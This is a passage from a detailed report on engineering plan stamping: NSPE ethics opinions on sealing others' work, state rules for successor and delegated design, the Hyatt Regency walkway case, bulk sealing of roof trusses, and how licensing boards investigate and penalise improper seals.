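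The panel found this ethical, provided the engineer exercised direction and control and gave the material "a careful and detailed review". It described this use of technicians as customary, and as a way to give each task to the people with the most suitable training. It claimed to be following the same reasoning as the year before, but it required a stricter review than the "some detail" required then. Even a careful reviewer in an office can check only what the technicians recorded, and a stained patch of ground they overlooked would not be in the photographs. The engineer's control over the work therefore depended on the training and instructions the technicians received before they left, and the opinion gives few details of either.

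NSPE's Case 97-1 dealt more directly with workload. An engineer with a 35-hour government job also worked about 32 hours a week as the engineer in responsible charge at a private engineering and surveying firm. The firm gave him a tenth of its stock and 5% of gross billings on engineering work that needed a seal. The arrangement would end if any of the firm's three principals obtained an engineering licence.

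The panel said he might be "stretching his role" but would not call it unethical without more evidence. It also rejected the argument that the 5% could compromise his judgment, on the grounds that the same objection would apply to almost any pay not based on hours. That seems too generous, because he earned more whenever the firm billed for more sealed work, while his 67-hour week left little time for more supervision.

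The panel approved a third arrangement in December 1997. In Case 97-7, an engineer at a utility company had trained a technician to design small single-storey buildings and had carefully reviewed and sealed all the drawings. The company then moved the engineer to another department with different duties. He continued to direct the technician and to review and seal the drawings the technician brought him. A second engineer knew about this and did not report it.

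NSPE's panel found both engineers ethical. It put little weight on the organisation chart because the first engineer still had "direct day-to-day oversight" of the technician. The two also followed a clear procedure. The panel could accept the day-to-day oversight as one of the facts, but in a real investigation it would be the main thing to prove, since the engineer now had a job in another department.

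### What separates the permitted cases from the forbidden ones

| Case | Who did the work | What the engineer named on it did | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-7 | A licensed assistant | Never saw the documents | Unethical |
| 86-2 | Registered engineers and unregistered graduates | Helped set the concept and reviewed parts, without a detailed check | Unethical |
| 90-6 (second question) | Staff using CADD | Directed and controlled the work | Ethical if reviewed in some detail |
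| 91-8 | Technicians | Supervised without going to the sites, then reviewed their material | Ethical |
| 97-1 | Staff of a small firm | Supervised part-time and was always on call | Ethical, with doubts |
| 97-7 | One technician | Directed the work from another department and reviewed every document | Ethical |

The panel's decisions are fairly consistent. In both cases where it forbade the practice, the engineer named on the document had not properly reviewed it. In the cases where it permitted the practice, the engineer either had reviewed the work or had to do so as a condition of approval. The subordinates' qualifications do not explain the difference, because the panel let engineers rely on technicians in two cases and refused to let the chief engineer rely on registered engineers.

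Early involvement does not explain it either, because the chief engineer in Case 86-2 was involved from the concept onwards and still failed. He would also fail the NCEES rule, which requires a final review in addition to early involvement.

The reasoning is much less consistent than the results. In Case 97-7, the panel wrote that its 1991 opinion had taken "a contrary position" to Case 86-2, then said on the next page that it was "not difficult to reconcile" its new decision with the earlier ones. It reconciled them partly by noting that the subordinates in Case 86-2 were licensed and presumably qualified. This is an odd point in support of the technician, who had no licence, and it omits the unregistered graduates whose plans the chief engineer had also sealed.

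Later opinions disagree about how much of Case 86-2 still stood after NSPE's panel modified it. In an opinion about altered antenna drawings, the panel called the case instructive and quoted its sentence about performing all the tasks, without mentioning the modification. NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (2021) cites both cases as allowing a seal if the engineer "directed the design and then reviewed the drawings in detail", again omitting the word "some". A footnote adds that the society's position statement, which rules out a seal based on later review alone, "goes further".

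### Correction or lower standard?

There is a good case that the panel was correcting a mistake. An engineer who had to perform every task could not use a drafter, and the profession had never worked that way. The panel had accepted delegation in 1964. The American Surveyor essay makes the same point about surveying, where responsible charge has only ever required the licensee to make or approve the key decisions. The 1986 wording was also a poor ethical rule in practice, because a rule that nearly everyone breaks does not help identify the people who do something worse.

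The panel may instead have lowered the standard to fit the amount of work. It justified the change by pointing to what engineers generally did, and cited no evidence that a review in "some detail" caught enough errors. The firm could have met the original standard. One chief engineer could not check everything, but the registered engineers who had prepared the plans could have sealed them, as the panel had recommended. This would have made more people personally responsible for the work, and perhaps cost more in insurance. But it would not have guaranteed better supervision, since Leininger writes that some firms forced employees to seal documents they had not supervised or even glanced at, on the theory that the firm would pay for any mistakes.

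State rules from the same period help decide between the two explanations, because they bound licensees without requiring engineers to do all the work themselves. The *Conduct* chapter of the Wisconsin Administrative Code had defined "direction and control" since January 1974 as direct, personal and active supervision. The definition excluded casual supervision, casual review of prepared plans, taking responsibility for work without controlling it, and delegating "any decision requiring professional judgement".

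Wisconsin kept its definition of supervision when it rewrote its rules in November 1986, the year of the chief engineer's case. The Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing's *Order Adopting Rules* (1986) also expressly allowed registered engineers to let another registrant seal their work, provided they worked under that person's personal direction and control. A chief engineer could therefore seal the work of registered staff on that condition.

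The chief engineer in Case 86-2 would probably have failed this test. His reviews of parts of the design were more than casual, but his staff must have made many professional judgments he never saw. The Wisconsin definition is hard to follow literally in a firm full of registered engineers, because it bans delegating "any" such decision. But it identifies the decisions the sealing engineer must control, while the phrase "some detail" leaves the engineer to decide how much checking is enough.

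New Jersey adopted its rules on responsible charge in May 1985, according to the New Jersey Administrative Code's *State Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (2000). The code's current *Professional engineers* section requires "regular and effective supervision" and records to prove it. An engineer does not meet this standard if they give plans a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" instead of enough direction and quality control. The state amended the section in 2020, so this wording may be newer than the panel's retreat.

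Both explanations are partly right. The panel was correct to abandon the idea that engineers must do all the work themselves, but it could have done so and still required a detailed check. The phrase "in some detail" did weaken the requirement, and the panel justified it by prevailing practice. The effect on later decisions seems to have been small, because in the later cases above the panel never approved a seal by an engineer who had skipped the review. The case of the part-time engineer came closest, and the panel gave him the benefit of the doubt.

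None of these opinions sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of projects. A chief engineer whose firm doubles its output could spend half as long on each set of plans and still claim to have reviewed them all in some detail.

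## Sealing designs that came from outside the engineer's office

The chief engineer in Case 86-2 at least had authority over the people whose plans he sealed. An engineer has much less authority over a manufacturer, a steel fabricator or an engineer who has left the project, but clients may still want one engineer to seal everything.

### Manufacturers' equipment

The NSPE Board of Ethical Review's Case 19-11, *Signing and Sealing*, concerns an engineer who was planning how to connect a manufactured alarm and public address system to a state laboratory's existing speakers and alarm triggers. Some of the drawings showed these connections. The rest were the manufacturer's standard cabinet drawings, which it had altered at the engineer's request so the cabinet would fit the laboratory's systems. The laboratory asked the engineer to seal all the drawings.

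The panel concluded that sealing the manufacturer's drawings would be unethical because the engineer had no part in the original design and no control over the manufacturer's changes. Evidently, the panel did not consider asking for a change to be the same as directing it. It advised the engineer to seal only the connection drawings and, if the cabinet drawings also needed a seal, to have the manufacturer find another engineer to seal those. It did not discuss whether the first engineer could have sealed the cabinet drawings after recalculating everything.

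In *Equipment Design Certification* (NSPE Board of Ethical Review, Case 20-6, 2021), an engineer suspected another engineer of plan stamping. She managed a building for a public body that was installing new equipment with electrical, mechanical and structural parts. The state required a design release, a filing signed by a licensed professional. She had followed the design and knew who had done each portion, but the release named an engineer she had not known was involved. His firm's website listed electrical work as its specialty.

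The panel agreed that this looked like rubber-stamping at first sight, but it would not infer misconduct from a website and a limited internet search. Manufacturers do not always employ engineers licensed in all fifty states. Some work with outside engineers who know the equipment well enough, and have worked on it enough, to claim responsible charge. The manager could have missed that work. The panel told her to ask the engineer and the manufacturer about his role, and to consider a complaint to the licensing board depending on their answers.

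That is sensible advice for someone about to accuse a colleague, but she had stronger evidence than the website because she had also watched the design develop. The NSPE Board of Ethical Review conceded that this left reasonable questions about who was responsible for the design. The Board also noted that some state boards let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated", although a footnote to the opinion quotes NSPE's statement that later review is not enough. Meeting either standard would not make an electrical engineer competent to seal the structural part.

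### Taking over another engineer's design

When an engineer retires, falls ill or loses the client halfway through a job, another engineer has to finish it. The successor cannot have directed work that was already done, so several states have separate rules for these cases. Under these rules, the successor can generally reuse the drawings but must redo the engineering behind them.

Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* (2019), an engineer who wants to reuse another engineer's sealed plans must:

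- rethink and rework "the entire design process", and keep complete records to prove it
- have documented calculations, site visits and research ready to produce on demand
- notify the original engineer, or whoever has taken over that engineer's interests, by certified letter or another verifiable method before sealing
- remove the original title block, seal and signature and add their own

A successor engineer does not have to redraw the plans. If the engineer recalculates a column and gets the same size, the old sheet can stay. An earlier version of the Florida Administrative Code rule required evidence that the successor had "in fact recreated all the work", and the state still uses that phrase for architects in the code's *Procedures for a Successor Architect Adopting as His Own the Work*. Relying on a sealed land survey or soil report does not count as adopting it, so an engineer designing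 a garage frame does not have to drill the soil again.

The NCEES model rules are similar. They apply when the original engineer is unavailable, when the work adapts a standard plan to a new site, or when the design carries the seal of an engineer from another state. The successor engineer, who takes over the design, must perform all the professional services and build a complete design file, including design criteria, calculations and code research. The successor doesn't have to redo the drafting, but has the burden of proving that the other requirements were met.

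In California, a successor engineer need only meet the state's ordinary test of responsible charge to take over. An engineer who only modifies a project needs to be in responsible charge of just the modification and the parts it affects. The original engineer remains responsible for the original work, with some statutory exceptions.

North Carolina generally requires an engineer to control the work throughout its development, but it allows a review instead for standard plans. A restaurant chain might build from the same drawings in twenty towns, and repeating every calculation for each site would achieve little. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Certification of Standard Design Plans* (2009) lets a local engineer review the plans for code compliance, design adequacy and adaptation to the site. The local engineer then adds a second seal and a statement that the plans have been "properly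 examined", and assumes responsibility for them. The rule applies only if a licensed engineer prepared and certified the original, so it does not help someone holding an unlicensed designer's plans. Florida's rule also covers only plans that another engineer has already sealed.

In the antenna case that the NSPE Board of Ethical Review considered, the prime consultant took none of these steps. The consultant crossed out the notes on another engineer's sealed preliminary drawings, sealed the drawings and included them in the final set without telling that engineer. The project manager said this avoided a delay in sending out the bid documents. The Board found the consultant's conduct unethical and doubted whether the consultant had the technical competence to take responsibility for an antenna system.

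### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In delegated design, the original engineer stays on the project and assigns part of the design to someone else. Steel connections are a common example. A 1992 opinion from the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors described two ways of handling them. The engineer of record may design the connections and leave the fabricator to translate them into shop drawings, the detailed sheets used in the factory. Alternatively, the fabricator may design them, but an Idaho engineer in responsible charge of that work must then seal the shop drawings. In both cases, the engineer of record remains responsible for the adequacy of the overall design.

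Both arrangements can work if everyone knows which one they are using. That was not clear at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby on July 17, 1981, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, gives the fullest account of the engineers' part in the collapse.

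Jack Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm, and the structural drawings carried his seal. Daniel Duncan, an employee, was the project engineer. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one, and each walkway rested separately on the rods. The fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, an upper set to hold the fourth-floor walkway and a lower set to hang the second-floor walkway from it. The connections between the rods and the fourth-floor beams now had to carry both walkways, which doubled their load.

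Nobody had properly designed those connections. Duncan testified that he meant the fabricator to design them, but his drawings left out load information that was in his preliminary sketches, and they showed the connections as if he had already designed them. Havens drew them on that basis. Even the original version fell short of the city's building code. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) gives one estimate that it had only 60% of the required strength.

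The firm had several chances to catch the mistake. Its procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, whose failure would bring down the whole structure. Instead, a technician compared sizes and materials with the design drawings. The technician asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two, and Duncan answered that it was "basically the same". He gave an architect a similar assurance without doing the necessary calculations. After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid the firm extra to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the firm checked only the roof steel and reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

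After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found both men guilty of gross negligence and misconduct, and the licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's. One finding against Gillum was that he sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. His own employee had produced the drawings, so this was not a plan-stamping case in the usual sense.

On appeal, the engineers argued that engineers customarily left connections to fabricators, but the court replied that custom could not override a statute. Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless the engineer attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. The law also exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, and the court found it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to let licensed engineers escape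 responsibility by relying on people the board could not discipline. It therefore called the duty "non-delegable" and upheld discipline against Gillum for Duncan's failures as well as his own, failures that would have exposed both engineers to discipline even if the walkways had not fallen.

The court based its decision on Missouri's statute and added that the legislature could let engineers rely on fabricators if it wished. The court did not forbid engineers to delegate the work, but Gillum remained responsible for it.

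Florida's rules address the confusion between Duncan and Havens more directly. The Florida Administrative Code's *Request for and Review of Delegated Engineering Documents* (1993) requires an engineer of record who delegates work to put the engineering requirements in writing. When the documents come back, the engineer of record must confirm that an engineer prepared them, that they meet the written criteria, and that their effect on the overall project generally conforms with the engineer of record's intent. *Delegation of Engineering Documents* (2024), in the same code, requires the engineer who takes on the delegated work to read those requirements and determine the scope of the job. Under these rules, an engineer in Duncan's position could not delegate a connection by leaving the loads off a drawing.

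### Roof trusses and the index-sheet seal

The most routine delegated design in American housebuilding is probably the wood roof truss, a flat frame of timbers joined by toothed metal plates. A roof may need dozens in different shapes. The truss factory usually buys its plates from a company that also supplies the design software and has engineers who can seal the drawings.

MiTek's *Open Letter to Our Valued Customers* (2025) argues that the company's engineers seal their own work and so are not plan stamping. A technician at the factory enters the dimensions, loads and supports, and the software produces a preliminary design for quotes and stock planning. If the job needs a seal, the technician presses "Send". The program sends MiTek only the inputs, though many customers believe it sends the finished design for review. MiTek's engineers then run a new design "from scratch" on their own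 computers, where they control the lumber values, plate properties and other settings.

MiTek has an obvious interest in this description, which the letter says should protect its customers and engineers from accusations. The description is also old. *Truss Technician vs. Engineer* (Dexter, 2004) gave nearly the same account in a trade magazine. The argument is good for the software, because an engineer who controls the program and its material values has made decisions that affect every truss. But running the same inputs through the same kind of program will not reveal that the technician entered the wrong load. Simpson Strong-Tie's *Component Review* page describes its competing service as a review of components designed with its software, and promises sealed drawings within 12 business hours. The two services may differ little in practice, but describing the work as a "review" is much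 riskier under an involvement rule.

A cover sheet by Powell (2022), for a building in Puyallup, Washington, refers to 26 consecutively numbered drawings. Others cover a single truss. Two MiTek sheets, Sevier (2022) and Sevier (2025), are dated a little over two years apart, and their drawing numbers differ by about 15.7 million. If the company numbers its drawings in one sequence without gaps, it produces about seven million a year. The drawing numbers don't show how many engineers share the work, so we can't use them to work out how long an engineer spends on each drawing.

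The model building code, as quoted in *Truss Design Process Summary* (2024), calls for a seal on "each individual truss design drawing" when the building's designer, the building official or state law requires one, so a large roof can need many seals. *Cooperation in Florida Leads to Truss Cover Sheet Rulemaking Victory* (Caldwell, 2001) reports that truss makers in western Florida persuaded local building departments to accept one sealed index sheet instead, but had to stop after the state board's executive director interpreted the engineering law. They then lobbied for a change in the rules.

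The resulting Florida Administrative Code's *Design of Structures Utilizing Prefabricated Wood Trusses* took its cited form in 2003. An engineer may seal the index sheet alone if it contains:

- the names, addresses and licence numbers of the truss engineer and any structural engineer of record
- the project's location
- the building code, design criteria and loads
- any computer program used for the engineering
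- a list of the drawings, with the date and sequence number of each

Each drawing still carries the truss engineer's name and licence number. The rule saves the engineer from marking every sheet but does not relax the test of responsible charge. In SBC Magazine's *TPI/WTCA Letter on FBPE Implementation* (2003), the truss industry's associations told manufacturers that this would free engineers from "endless stamping" and leave more time for design. That could be true, but the rule does not require engineers to spend the saved time on design, and it does not limit the number of drawings.

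The limit on what the seal covers is clearer. Florida distinguishes an engineer who designs individual trusses from one who designs the whole truss system, including its bracing, connections and layout. The associations' letter welcomed the removal of a proposed requirement to seal the layout in every case. Truss engineers often could not lawfully seal it. SBC Magazine's *A New Solution to an Old Problem* explains that in Texas, unlicensed staff draw the placement diagrams without an engineer's direct supervision, so an engineer could not legally seal them. Some local officials try to fill the gap. Prince William County's *Framing Plans for Wood Trusses Metal Plate Connected* (2024) requires sealed truss drawings. If the builder waives the county's plan review, the architect or engineer of record must also attach a completed cover sheet.

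### Why bulk sealing works for trusses, and where it stops

Trusses suit this system because most of the engineering judgment went into the method beforehand. Designing one truss is a narrow problem, and its loads, supports and dimensions fit on the drawing. ANSI/TPI 1, a published standard that the model building codes incorporate, governs the calculation and divides the responsibilities. The engineer also works with known software. For delegated work, Florida accepts sealed computer printouts in place of manual calculations if they include the assumptions, inputs and outputs needed to evaluate them (Florida Administrative Code, 2024). Another engineer can therefore repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

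An engineer can seal an inadequate design because the information supplied was wrong. In *Improving the Practice of Residential Wood Truss Roof Systems*, the structural engineer Brent Maxfield recounts designing a house for a close relative and receiving a full set of sealed truss drawings. He noticed that the web members of a girder truss, which supports other trusses, carried too little load. The manufacturer told him the design was correct because an engineer had stamped it. After an argument, Maxfield was allowed to speak to that engineer, who quickly saw the problem. A technician had chosen the wrong type of adjoining truss, which put the load in the wrong place. Later, a sealed repair for another girder on the same house was inadequate, again because the manufacturer had given the engineer the wrong information.

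Maxfield concludes that the stamp gives "a false sense of security". The cover sheets support him on one point. Powell accepts responsibility only for the truss components and leaves the building designer responsible for whether they suit the building. For many houses, that designer need not be an engineer. Maxfield wants truss manufacturers to employ engineers who would check the loads and seal a coordinated roof system.

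The industry association's executive director, himself an engineer, replied in STRUCTURE magazine's *Pre-Manufactured Wood Trusses* that the existing division works very well and that failures come mainly from poor communication. If trusses were a systemic problem, he argues, his association would hear about it daily. Two errors on one house do not prove otherwise. But his argument is weaker for mistakes that nobody notices, and an undersized girder may stand for years before it has to carry heavy snow. A wrong input is also a failure of communication, so the two engineers' disagreement is partly about who should catch it.

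MiTek has automated resealing even further for builders who put up the same house on another site. Its *Auto Reseal of Truss Design Drawings* (2024) lets the customer enter a new job name and address and receive newly sealed drawings within minutes. An engineer steps in if the building code has changed. The service is for buildings with identical design parameters, which don't need a new calculation. But the only automatic check MiTek describes concerns the code, so the customer apparently has to notice if the new site gets more snow. The NCEES model rules also require a digital signature to be under the engineer's sole control. It is not obvious how drawings sealed without an engineer's attention would meet that condition, unless approving the original job counts as approving the copies.

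These arguments would also apply to some other products. A factory-made steel frame for a garage opening, sold in a few sizes with tested connections and a table of permitted loads, is similar to a truss. A custom frame is harder to justify because someone has to choose the bracing system and trace the forces into the walls and foundation. A whole house is harder still, because a program can calculate every member correctly but connect two of them poorly or put a load where nothing supports it.

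## How boards detect, prove and punish plan stamping

A licensing board usually learns about an improper seal from a complaint. Florida publishes enough about its disciplinary cases to follow one from beginning to end. The case below was about negligence, but a plan-stamping case would go through the same steps.

### From complaint to order

In April 2024 an engineering and surveying firm complained that a Florida engineer had sealed a report without enough knowledge or experience, and had acted deceitfully. The complaint went to the Florida Engineers Management Corporation, which investigates and prosecutes cases under contract to the state's engineering board. Its staff have 30 days to decide whether a complaint is legally sufficient, meaning that the alleged facts, if true, would show a violation of the engineering law.

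Many complaints do not get past the staff's review for sufficiency. The Florida Engineers Management Corporation's *2nd Quarter Report* records 42 complaints against licensed engineers received between October and December 2025. By the end of the quarter, staff had found 18 sufficient and 12 insufficient, and had not decided on the other 12.

Once a complaint passes screening, the engineer must receive a copy within 15 days. This is fair, but it also gives an engineer accused of plan stamping time to study the drawings before anyone asks about them.

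An investigator then gathers the evidence and often sends the sealed documents to a consultant for a technical opinion. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has two investigators and uses outside technical advisors for complaints about competence. It limits how many reviews each advisor does in a year, tries to pick one from another part of the state, and offers up to ten hours of continuing-education credit instead of a fee. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the director of New Mexico's board recommends that investigators take screenshots of websites and social media posts before anyone deletes them. This should work well against people who advertise engineering without a licence, but less well against an engineer who quietly seals other people's drawings.

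In January 2025 the Florida case reached a probable cause panel, which decides whether the evidence justifies a formal charge. The panel of three engineers recommended a $1,000 fine, $3,475 in costs, a reprimand, two years' probation and coursework. The charge was negligence and did not include the deceit that the firm had alleged.

An engineer who faces a formal charge can dispute the facts before an administrative law judge or settle, and many settle. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* page lists 23 orders against engineers and others for 2022 to 2026, all of them consent orders, in which the respondent accepts findings and penalties without a full hearing. The terms can be more lenient than they first appear. In an agreed order on the Washington Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Disciplinary Actions* page, the board suspended an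 engineer's licence for a year but stayed the suspension on conditions that included a $5,000 fine.

The Florida engineer also settled. The agreed terms dropped the fine and probation the panel had recommended but raised the costs by $500 (Florida Board of Professional Engineers, 2026). The board accepted them unanimously on December 11, 2025, twenty months after the complaint. Florida expects its staff to finish a case or refer it to the board within a year, but at the end of 2025 they had 76 cases older than that, including one from December 2020.

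Some cases end without discipline. The Mississippi Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Surveyors' *Board Disciplinary Actions* page mentions letters of education, and Florida's board sends letters of guidance. For minor violations, Florida can also issue a citation, which becomes a final order under rule *61G15-19.0071* if the engineer does not dispute it within 30 days. Other engineers give up their licences before the board can punish them. At the same December meeting, the board let two engineers accused of violating earlier orders do so. The panel had recommended fining each of them $2,500 and suspending one for five years and the other for one year.

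An engineer who loses can appeal to a court but may gain little. In *Hansen v. Florida Engineers Management Corp* (2003), a Florida appeals court upheld the revocation of an engineer's licence. The court reduced only the fine, because the corporation conceded that $5,000 was more than the statute allowed for that charge.

A disciplinary order in one state can also lead to penalties in others. Since February 2025, Alabama has required licensees to report discipline by another board within 30 days, and Oregon allows 45. Boards also share information directly. West Virginia's board reports its orders to a national database, the NCEES Enforcement Exchange, according to *West Virginia PE Disciplinary Actions*, an article by PDH-Pro, which sells continuing-education courses. Alabama recently revoked the licence of an engineer whom several other states had already disciplined. It fined another engineer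 $500 for answering "No" when a renewal form asked about discipline elsewhere.

### What proves that nobody supervised

In a plan-stamping case, a board has to prove that somebody sealed a design without controlling it. The seal counts in the engineer's favour, because a board normally takes it as a sign of control. In one case on the State of Oregon's *Disciplinary Actions* page, a licensee had entered private land without notifying the owner. The board reasoned that the licensee had sealed and signed the project and "was thus in control" of it, and so was responsible for giving notice.

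The best witness about the steel garage frame is the person who drew it, because they know who chose the column size and whether the engineer ever called. But an unlicensed designer who admits to choosing the column may be admitting to unlicensed practice, and an employee who testifies may lose their job. A former employee has less to fear, although the engineer's lawyer will ask why they left.

The project file is often better evidence because the engineer cannot easily create it afterwards. If it contains only a finished set that arrived and left on the same afternoon, the engineer has a lot to explain. How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. In North Carolina, where the licensee must demonstrate responsible charge, an empty file could decide the case. Elsewhere, the engineer can say that all the instructions were given by phone, and the board has to show otherwise.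 (New York's prosecutors had an easier job in *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, where they only had to point to a missing written evaluation.)

Invoices show who hired the engineer and for how much. If the designer paid a flat fee per sheet and the homeowner never dealt with the engineer, the engineer appears to have sold a seal. A low fee alone proves little, because an experienced engineer may need little time for a simple frame. The fee is stronger evidence alongside time sheets or a count of the other designs the engineer sealed that day.

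An engineer's own answers may settle whether they supervised the work, but they can also point to a different offence. One complaint on the Florida list concerns an engineer who sealed a report on storm or other damage to a property and later testified about it at a trial. According to the complaint, the engineer admitted being unable to do moment calculations, which work out how strongly a load bends a structural member. This would be good evidence of incompetence, but it does not show who wrote the report, since an incompetent engineer could have written it all. The probable cause panel first had the case on its agenda in September 2024, and it was still awaiting further review at the end of 2025.

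A false claim to have inspected a building is easier to disprove than a false claim to have supervised its design. Investigators can compare an inspection certificate with the building, but they can't tell from the building who supervised the design. In a 2016 case before the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, an engineer had certified personally inspecting a porch roof and a patio enclosure. A building inspector found the roof work unfinished, and officials who later watched the enclosure's demolition saw that its masonry walls had no foundation. The engineer accepted a two-year suspension.

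A board can avoid having to prove who supervised a design by charging the engineer with another offense, such as negligence. If a column is too thin, a consultant can recalculate it and the board can prove negligence that way. Florida's penalties give prosecutors little reason to attempt the harder charge of plan stamping.

### Florida's penalties for sealing unsupervised work

Florida's rule *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances* (2025) sets a range of penalties for engineers who seal documents they neither prepared nor supervised. The range depends on the engineer's number of earlier violations.

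| Violation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reprimand, $1,000 fine per count, two years' probation with plans review, basic ethics course | $2,500 fine and one-year suspension, then two years' probation |
| Second | Reprimand, $2,500 fine per count, two-year suspension, then two years' probation, intermediate ethics course | $5,000 fine per count and five-year suspension, then five years' probation |
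| Third or later | $5,000 fine and permanent revocation | The same |

The board can go outside these ranges if clear and convincing evidence shows aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Earlier discipline and refusing to admit the violation count against the engineer. A clean record and repaying the damage help, and the board may consider how the penalty would affect the engineer's livelihood. The board can also settle a case on terms outside the ranges, as it did in the December case.

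For a first offence, negligence has the same minimum penalty as plan stamping but a higher maximum, a two-year suspension followed by five years' probation. So a prosecutor who has a defective drawing can seek a longer suspension for negligence than for plan stamping, and needs less evidence to get it. Plan stamping becomes the more serious charge only at the third violation, when the penalty is permanent revocation. Even an engineer who forgets to seal a document can receive a $2,500 fine and a one-year suspension.

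An engineer on probation with plans review submits a list of all the plans they have prepared, and a consultant picks three sets to review six months after the order. If all three are satisfactory, the reviews may stop there. If not, the consultant reviews three more at eighteen months and the engineer faces a new investigation. Three of the first 217 cases on the Florida list began with failed reviews of this kind.

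This check could miss plan stamping, though, because the rule requires plan sets but not drafts, time records or interviews with the people who drew them. An engineer who kept sealing the work of a good unlicensed designer could pass. The sample is also fixed at three sets, whether the engineer seals ten designs in six months or several thousand.

The engineer must also pay for the investigation, which often costs more than the fine. In August 2025, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers ordered an engineer who had sealed deficient drawings for a carport and renovation to pay a $1,000 fine and $4,216 in costs.

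### 724 counts over a dead engineer's seal

The best illustration of how long an improper seal can go unnoticed is a case of forgery rather than plan stamping. Florida's board accuses an unlicensed man of using the seal, signature and licence number of his father, an engineer who died in 2018. Local 10 News' *Unlicensed engineer faces millions in fines* (2025) describes a 293-page complaint with 724 counts, each for a separate document. The man denies the allegations and says the board has the wrong person.

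Most of the documents concerned inspections of plumbing, electrical and mechanical work in and around Miami. According to ENR's *Florida Board*, the case began when a contractor or public agency noticed irregularities in the inspection reports and complained about the father. Investigators then found that he was dead. The corporation received the complaint in June 2024, about six years after the alleged forgeries began.

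The usual checks would not have helped much. The son allegedly renewed his father's licence and redirected the contact details to himself. An official who looked up the licence would have found it current, and one who wrote to the father might have got a reply from the son. One employer did ask the son for a valid licence and dismissed him when he could not produce one. Other engineers later re-inspected the buildings and found no safety hazards, so no accident would have exposed the reports either.

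The board asked for up to $5,000 per count, or about $3.6 million, but it can't collect the money itself. If the man doesn't pay, the case goes to the state's Department of Business and Professional Regulation, which can seek court judgments and liens, garnish wages or hire a collection agency. ENR points out that he may not have $3.6 million or could go bankrupt, and that the department has limited resources for pursuing him. The board also referred the case to the police, who had brought no charges by June 2025. The board's investigator said that forging a dead man's signature is complicated to prosecute "because there's no victim".

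The case has moved slowly since. In December 2024, Local 10 News' *Board escalates case against South Florida engineer* (2024) reported that the investigator was preparing it for the probable cause panel in March. At the end of 2025 the allegations were still undecided, and the corporation listed the case for the board's February 2026 meeting. On March 12, 2026, the board closed two smaller forgery cases from the same agenda with a $5,000 fine in each, one over a building in North Bay Village and the other over a project in Doral. The closest precedent for the large case is a February 2024 order in which the Florida Board of Professional Engineers fined an unlicensed respondent $75,000 for 15 counts of forging two dead engineers' seals. At the same $5,000 per count, all 724 counts in the large case would come to the full $3.6 million.

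Plan stamping is probably harder to detect than the use of the dead father's seal. His death certificate is enough to show that he sealed nothing after 2018, but a plan stamper is alive and licensed, and will confirm the seal to any official who calls.

### What boards mostly punish

The published orders give a rough idea of which offences boards manage to prove. The counts below treat a case as plan stamping only if the summary describes a licensee sealing work they neither prepared nor supervised. Sealing with a lapsed licence and using somebody else's seal are separate categories. Oregon and Alabama include surveyors, and none of the four boards is an architects' board.

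| Source | Period | Cases | Plan stamping | Most common other violations | Median fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland Department of Labor | 2022 to May 2026 | 23 | None clear, one possible | Continuing education (12), lapsed licence (7) | $1,500 |
| State of Oregon | May 2016 to mid-2025 | 30 | None | Unreported discipline elsewhere (13), unlicensed or lapsed (9) | $1,000 |
| Alabama Board | One newsletter, 2026 | 5 | None | One each of five kinds | $750 |
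| Texas, as counted by PDH-Pro | 2024 to 2025 | 31 | 8 | Unlicensed practice (6) | Not given |

Maryland's possible case has the largest fine in its group, $5,000 for "signing and sealing ( X) projects". The X is apparently a placeholder for the number of projects, and the summary may also omit the reason for the fine. The case could involve plan stamping or another lapsed licence. Oregon's summaries are clearer, but they don't explain why most of the 13 licensees who failed to report discipline had been disciplined. Some of them may have stamped plans in another state. A count would be more reliable if these boards followed the Arizona Board of Technical Registration, whose *Disciplinary Actions* page links to the full order or consent agreement, including the board's findings of fact.

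In Maryland and Oregon, boards mostly punish violations they can easily prove from their own records. Continuing education, licence status and unreported discipline account for 42 of the 53 orders. A clerk with access to the licence database could detect nearly all of these. The fines suggest that the boards do not reserve their attention for the worst conduct. Maryland's standard fine for missing continuing education was $1,500, while two respondents who used an engineer's stamp without permission paid $1,000 each. The fine for a lapsed licence was usually about $300 per project, though one engineer paid only $1,700 for fifteen projects.

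Texas does not fit this pattern. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas* attributes 8 of 31 recent actions, or 26%, to engineers who sealed documents not prepared under their direct supervision, more than for any other violation. At that rate, Maryland and Oregon together would have had about 14 such cases instead of one at most. Texas may pursue plan stamping harder. But PDH-Pro lists these cases under the heading "Improper Use of Seal", which could easily cover other offences. For example, in August 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors imposed a $3,000 penalty on an unlicensed Houston firm for using the seal of an engineer who had not stamped anything or given permission. The Texas figure therefore suggests that boards can prove plan stamping, but it is not a good estimate of how often they do.

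Complaints in Florida show the same imbalance at an earlier stage. Among the first 217 cases on the corporation's list, about 100 allege that an engineer sealed deficient documents and 16 involve a forged or fake seal. Only three allege that the engineer was not in responsible charge:

- The first, from January 2022, alleges that an engineer let contractors make the decisions about seawalls. At the end of 2025 it was still with a consultant.
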